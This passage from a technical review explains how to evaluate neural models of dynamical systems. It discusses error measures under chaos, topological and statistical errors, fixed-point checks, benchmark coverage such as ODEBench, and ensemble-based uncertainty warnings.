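The usual score, the mean squared error, compares predicted and true states moment by moment. In a chaotic system, even a perfect model does badly on it, because small errors in the starting state grow exponentially. Suppose the Lyapunov exponent is 0.9, close to that of the Lorenz system, the states typically vary by about 1, and the measured starting state is off by one millionth. The error grows as 10⁻⁶ · e^(0.9t) and reaches 1 after about 15 time units. After that, the forecast is no closer to the truth than a random state from the same attractor, so its mean squared error is twice the variance. A forecast that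 always gives the average state has an error of one variance, so it scores better than the perfect model late in a rollout.

A wrong model can also score well if the rollout is short or starts where the model is accurate. The quadratic approximation to the Duffing force was very accurate for small swings around one valley, but it threw a particle out of the other. Göring and colleagues train with squared error but reject it as a test of whether a model has captured a system, because it breaks down under chaos, doesn't measure long-run properties and may not reveal a missing attractor.

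A simple alternative is the valid prediction time, the time until the error first exceeds a chosen threshold. If the starting error is ε and the threshold is θ, this is about ln(θ/ε)/λ in a chaotic system with Lyapunov exponent λ. With ε = 10⁻⁶, θ = 0.4 and λ = 0.9, the valid prediction time is about 14.3 time units, and making the starting error ten times smaller adds only 2.6. The divergence time that Seabourne and Cicirello used for their double pendulums is one such measure. Valid prediction time measures how long a forecast is useful, but not whether the model's behaviour afterwards is realistic.

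### Statistical and topological error

To compare long-run behaviour, we can ignore when each state occurs and compare how much time each trajectory spends in each region. For one variable, the Wasserstein-1 distance between two trajectories of equal length is the average absolute difference between their sorted values. If the true trajectory visits 1, 2 and 3 and the model visits 3, 1 and 2, the distance is 0. If the model visits 1, 2 and 6, the distance is 1.

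When a system has several variables, Göring and colleagues project both trajectories onto 1,000 random directions, compute the distance along each, and take the average. Their statistical error is the mean of this average over a grid of starting states. Projection shrinks the distances, so in a plane, a resting point misplaced by a distance of 1 gives a value of about 0.64.

Their topological error is the share of starting states for which the model ends up with the wrong kind of long-run behaviour. A system with *n* variables has *n* Lyapunov exponents, and their signs show the type of attractor: all are negative for a stable resting point, the largest is zero for a stable cycle, and at least one is positive for chaos. A starting state passes if the model meets three conditions:

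- Every exponent has the same sign as the true one.
- The largest exponent is within 25% of the true value.
- The two attractors are close together. The measure is the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point of one set to the nearest point of the other. For the Duffing system the limit was 0.4, and its two resting points are 6.32 apart.

The 25% rule does not work for a limit cycle, because the largest Lyapunov exponent is zero and the relative error is therefore undefined. The systems Göring and colleagues tested had fixed points or chaotic attractors, so the problem did not arise.

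Suppose a system has attractors at −1 and +1 with basins of equal size, and a learned model has only the one at +1. From any start in the left basin, the true state settles at −1 and the model's at +1, so the Wasserstein-1 distance over a long run is 2. In the right basin it is 0. The statistical error is the average, 1, and the topological error is 0.5. If the model also had a left attractor, at −0.9 and with the correct exponent, the statistical error would be 0.05 and the topological error 0. The topological error only counts failures, so unlike the statistical error it doesn't reflect the size of a mistake.

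Göring and colleagues prove that when a model misses an attractor, both errors are proportional to the volume of its basin, so they depend on which region the grid covers. If the left basin filled only a tenth of the grid, the errors would fall to 0.2 and 0.1, though the model would be no better. For a fishery that can collapse, the small basin may be the one that matters, so reporting the error for each basin separately is safer. Both errors also require true trajectories from every point on the grid, so in practice they are mostly limited to simulated systems.

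### Fixed points, conserved quantities and bifurcation diagrams

If a model represents a vector field, we can search it for states where the rate of change is zero and check whether these match the true system's resting points. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian at each point show whether the model has the right stability there.

Hübers, Mauel and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Inference Models for Ordinary Differential Equations*, compared the resting points predicted by two pretrained transformers with the true ones. Their own transformer, FIM-ODE, estimates a vector field directly from recordings, while the older ODEFormer outputs a formula. For a frictionless pendulum, FIM-ODE reproduced the recorded trajectory, but its vector field turned the neutral resting point at the bottom into weakly unstable spirals, with growth rates of 0.08 to 0.18 instead of 0. ODEFormer got that point right.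 For a model of an oscillating chemical reaction, FIM-ODE got the resting point right and ODEFormer did not. The true resting point is unstable, with a growth rate of 0.24, but ODEFormer's nearby resting point was stable, so its predicted reaction would stop oscillating.

In the chemical example, FIM-ODE's best candidate for a resting point was unstable, as it should be, but the rate of change there was 0.37, not zero, so it was not strictly a resting point. Another candidate nearby was stable. Researchers who apply this check to a neural network should report how close to zero the rate is.

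Drift in a conserved quantity H is useful because measuring it does not require a true trajectory. Yang and colleagues measure it as a share of the starting value of H. This ratio is partly arbitrary, because adding a constant to H changes the ratio without changing the dynamics. On the Lotka–Volterra orbit through (4, 1.5), H is 0.733, and adding 10 to H everywhere would make the relative drift about 15 times smaller. Dividing by the height of H above its minimum is better, because adding a constant does not change that height. The height is 0.137 on this orbit, so a drift of 0.1 is 73% of it, compared with 14% of the starting value.

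Yang and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting this drift together with the error on new starting states and the error over long horizons. In their results, however, each model has the same value for both errors, so they report only two distinct measures.

Several measures can miss the same error. Over many cycles, the Hamiltonian network that sent the populations backwards round the orbit through (4, 1.5) visits the same states for the same shares of time as the true system. Its drift and Wasserstein distance are both zero, and only comparing the two systems' states at each time would reveal the error.

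A bifurcation diagram plots the long-run states against a control parameter. Trede and colleagues compared the true and predicted diagrams of the Lorenz system at each parameter value. The resulting error can be averaged over the parameter, but this average can be small even when the predicted tipping point is in the wrong place. Suppose a model of the two coupled double-well units tips at D = 0.270 instead of 0.278 and is otherwise perfect. Between those values it predicts a state of about 3.30 where the true one is about 1.30, but the error averaged over D from 0.1 to 0.4 is only about 0.05. The location of the tipping point should therefore be reported as well.

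### Building a test of changed interactions

Researchers can test whether a model generalises to changed interactions by holding out a range of coupling strengths, as Trede and colleagues did with the Lorenz system's heating. They can also hold out networks, as Laber and colleagues did, or combinations of familiar factors, as in the robot tasks of Nam and colleagues. Each test should separate the change of interest from the other shifts that come with it.

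Consider the epidemic model again, with 10 neighbours for every town. If the epidemic persists, infection settles at 1 − 1/(10D). Suppose the training runs start with few infections and use D between 0.15 and 0.25, so the infected share never exceeds 0.6. At D = 0.5, infection climbs to 0.8. If the model fails there, either the coupling or the states could be responsible. Three tests separate them:

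1. Keep D at 0.2 and start the towns at 0.8, so that only the states are new.
2. Set D to 0.5 and score the predicted rates of change only at states below 0.6, so that only the coupling is new.
3. Set D to 0.5 and run the full forecast, so that both are new.

A test can also use new constants without producing new trajectories. For example, if the number of neighbours doubles to 20 and D falls from 0.2 to 0.1, towns that start at a common level follow exactly the same trajectory as before.

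Two reference models help interpret the scores. The first uses the true equations, with constants fitted to the same data. Its error shows how much error is due to noise, chaos and the solver. AutoODE played this role in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. The second ignores interactions and predicts each unit from its own state alone. If the error is 0.02 for the first reference, 0.50 for the second and 0.14 for the tested model, the tested model has removed 0.36 of the 0.48 that it could have removed, or 75%.

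Comparison with the model without interactions can also show that a test is useless. Towns that start at the same level stay equal, as the two ponds do. At D = 0.2, each town then follows dx/dt = x − 2x², which a network with no input from other towns can learn perfectly, so the test has to start the towns at different levels.

An evaluation also needs to check whether the test states leave the training support. Comparing the ranges of each variable is not enough. For example, the Lotka–Volterra equilibrium (3, 1.5) is inside the ranges of both densities on the orbit through (1, 1), but it is at least about 1.24 from every state on that orbit. Measuring the distance to the nearest training state reveals this gap. For a model with separate interaction terms, the relevant inputs are the pairs (xᵢ, xⱼ), because a new joint state of many towns may contain only pairs seen in training.

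One way to guarantee a gap is to remove a region from the training data. In one experiment, Hübers and colleagues took 50 observations of the FitzHugh–Nagumo neuron model, left out the 12 that fell in one quadrant of the state space, and scored the predictions in that quadrant.

The way a model is chosen can greatly change its measured error. Hübers and colleagues retrained FIM-ODE on a short recording of an oscillator and had no separate data for deciding which version from the training run to keep. Choosing the version with the lowest error on the test window gave an error of 0.028, while choosing by training error gave 0.178 on average. They disclose this and report both figures, but the first is not a fair test result because the test window was used to choose the version. When the test changes the interactions, a researcher can hold out the strongest couplings in the training range for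 choosing a model and use the test couplings only once.

A comparison on a single noisy recording could also easily rank the models in the wrong order. Before retraining, FIM-ODE's error on the same task averaged about 0.8 over 100 different samples of measurement noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

### What the benchmarks cover

Göring and colleagues surveyed the test systems in 59 papers on reconstructing dynamics from data, all published by 2023. Some papers fell into more than one category:

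| Kind of system | Count |
|---|---|
| Chaotic systems with three variables | 29 |
| Linear models and simple oscillators | 24 |
| Fluid dynamics and other partial differential equations | 13 |
| Experimental data | 6 |
| Systems with several attractors | 3 |

A bias towards test systems with one attractor makes generalisation look easier than it is. In such a system, every trajectory has the same long-run statistics, so one long recording is enough to learn them, even if the system is chaotic. Testing a model from a new starting state shows little more than whether it can predict the approach to an attractor it saw in training. Real ecosystems, brains and climates probably have several attractors.

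ODEBench, introduced with ODEFormer, is a collection of differential equations from many sciences, with two starting states for each. Hübers and colleagues used the 61 systems with at most three variables. A model receives one trajectory and estimates the law that produced it. The reconstruction task is to reproduce that trajectory, and the generalisation task is to predict a trajectory from a new starting state. A prediction succeeds if its R² exceeds 0.9.

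Hübers and colleagues also split the systems by formula. They had pretrained FIM-ODE on 600,000 random systems whose vector fields were polynomials of degree three or less. They counted ODEBench systems of this form as in-distribution and the others, such as those with sines or fractions, as out-of-distribution. The table gives success rates in percent for clean, complete recordings. It omits the separate result for the only out-of-distribution system with three variables.

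| Systems | FIM-ODE, recorded start | FIM-ODE, new start | ODEFormer, recorded start | ODEFormer, new start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 84.4 | 29.5 | 63.1 | 27.9 |
| One variable, in-distribution (11) | 100 | 54.5 | 86.4 | 59.1 |
| One variable, out-of-distribution (12) | 100 | 50.0 | 91.7 | 37.5 |
| Two variables, in-distribution (15) | 93.3 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Two variables, out-of-distribution (13) | 92.3 | 15.4 | 69.2 | 19.2 |
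| Three variables, in-distribution (9) | 16.7 | 0 | 11.1 | 5.6 |

FIM-ODE's performance dropped far more with a new starting state than with an unfamiliar kind of formula. The data give the rates of change along the recorded trajectory, whatever the formula is.

The effect of the formula itself is hard to judge from so few systems. On systems with two variables, FIM-ODE succeeded from new starting points in 8 of 30 cases in-distribution and 4 of 26 out-of-distribution. With half of the observations removed, the rates were almost equal, at 20.0% and 19.2%. A larger test on synthetic polynomials gives clearer evidence. When the degree rose from three to six, FIM-ODE's success rate fell only from 90.2% to 87.3% on recorded trajectories, but from 26.0% to 15.0% on new starting points. ODEFormer's success rate on new starting points also fell, from 18.5% to 11.3%, so the degree-six systems may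 simply be harder.

The split is relative to FIM-ODE. Sines and fractions were part of ODEFormer's pretraining, so the same systems are not out-of-distribution for it.

The R² threshold also affects the comparison. On new starting states with clean data, FIM-ODE leads by 29.5% to 27.9% at a threshold of 0.9, and by 41.8% to 35.2% at 0.8. R² compares trajectories point by point, so it penalises models on chaotic systems. This may partly explain the very low scores on three-variable systems, which include the Lorenz system. ODEBench tests new starting states but not new coupling strengths or networks, so a high score would be weak evidence that a model generalises to changed interactions.

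### Warnings while a model is in use

When a model is in use, there is no true trajectory to compare with its predictions, so any warning that they are poor has to come from the model and its training data. Two such warnings are a large distance to the nearest training state and drift in a quantity known to be conserved. The test of Trede and colleagues estimates how far a recurrent network can extrapolate when a control parameter changes.

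A more general method is to train an ensemble, a set of networks fitted to the same task, and see where their predictions disagree. Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin turn this into a significance test:

1. They draw random resamples of the training data and train one network on each. They used 50 networks for their simple systems and 20 for the worm's neurons.
2. At the training states, they calculate the variance of the networks' predicted rates of change, using random subsets of the networks. This shows how much disagreement is normal.
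3. At a new state, they calculate the same variance for each unit. If it is above 95% of the normal values, they reject the prediction as unreliable.

The test is designed to reject about 5% of predictions even under familiar conditions. The share of rejected predictions rose along with the error as the starting states moved further above the training range. In the simulated worm, the test accepted most of the forecast for the neuron that the model predicted well and rejected most of the forecast for the neuron whose forecast diverged.

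The test also gave false alarms. On the new network of 15 units, it indicated low confidence in the forecasts for protein interactions and population dynamics, although both looked accurate. This may be because the threshold is relative. If the variance is normally 0.000001, a value of 0.00001 is ten times higher and triggers a rejection, but the networks' forecasts still differ by only about 0.003.

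A test that measures only the variance of an ensemble's predictions can miss errors, which is more dangerous than raising false alarms. The mean squared error of the networks is this variance plus the squared error of their average prediction, so the test does not measure the error of the average. Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin note that the networks can agree closely on a prediction that is very wrong.

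ReLU networks can agree closely outside their training range and still be far from the true value. Suppose several of them are trained on x² between −3 and 3 and extrapolate with slopes between 5.9 and 6.1. At x = 6, their predictions lie between 26.7 and 27.3, while the true value is 36. The significance test might still reject this point if the networks agree even more closely inside the training range. But using the spread of about 0.3 on either side as a margin of error would underestimate the true error of about 9 by a factor of 30.

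Giampiccolo, Iacca and Marchetti (2026), in *A novel approach to quantify out-of-distribution uncertainty*, found that when neural ODEs or universal differential equations differed only in their random initial parameters, they tended to behave alike under new conditions, so ensembles of them risked being overconfident. They instead built ensembles whose members have different vector fields in chosen regions of the state space, while controlling how well each member fits the training data. The aim is to find some of the many laws that fit the same recordings. This made the uncertainty estimates more reliable on the Lotka–Volterra, damped-oscillator and Lorenz systems, and on a model of cell death with noisy, incomplete data. The gains were largest where ordinary ensembles were overconfident.

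Ordinary ensembles sometimes disagree enough on out-of-domain inputs to give a useful warning. *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs* (2024) examined ten neural operators, networks that map functions to functions, trained on the heat equation. Their internal weights differed widely. The last layer brought their outputs together for familiar inputs but not for out-of-domain ones. Whether an ordinary ensemble gives such a warning therefore seems to depend on the architecture and the problem. A researcher can check this in advance by withholding one regime from training and comparing the ensemble's spread there with its actual error.

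The method of Giampiccolo and colleagues requires someone to choose the regions where the ensemble members should differ, and a region nobody thought of gets no extra diversity. Where the data do not constrain the law at all, the size of the spread also depends on how strongly training pushes the members apart, so it is not the probability that a forecast is right. If every member includes only pairwise interactions, none of them can represent a three-way interaction, however much they differ.
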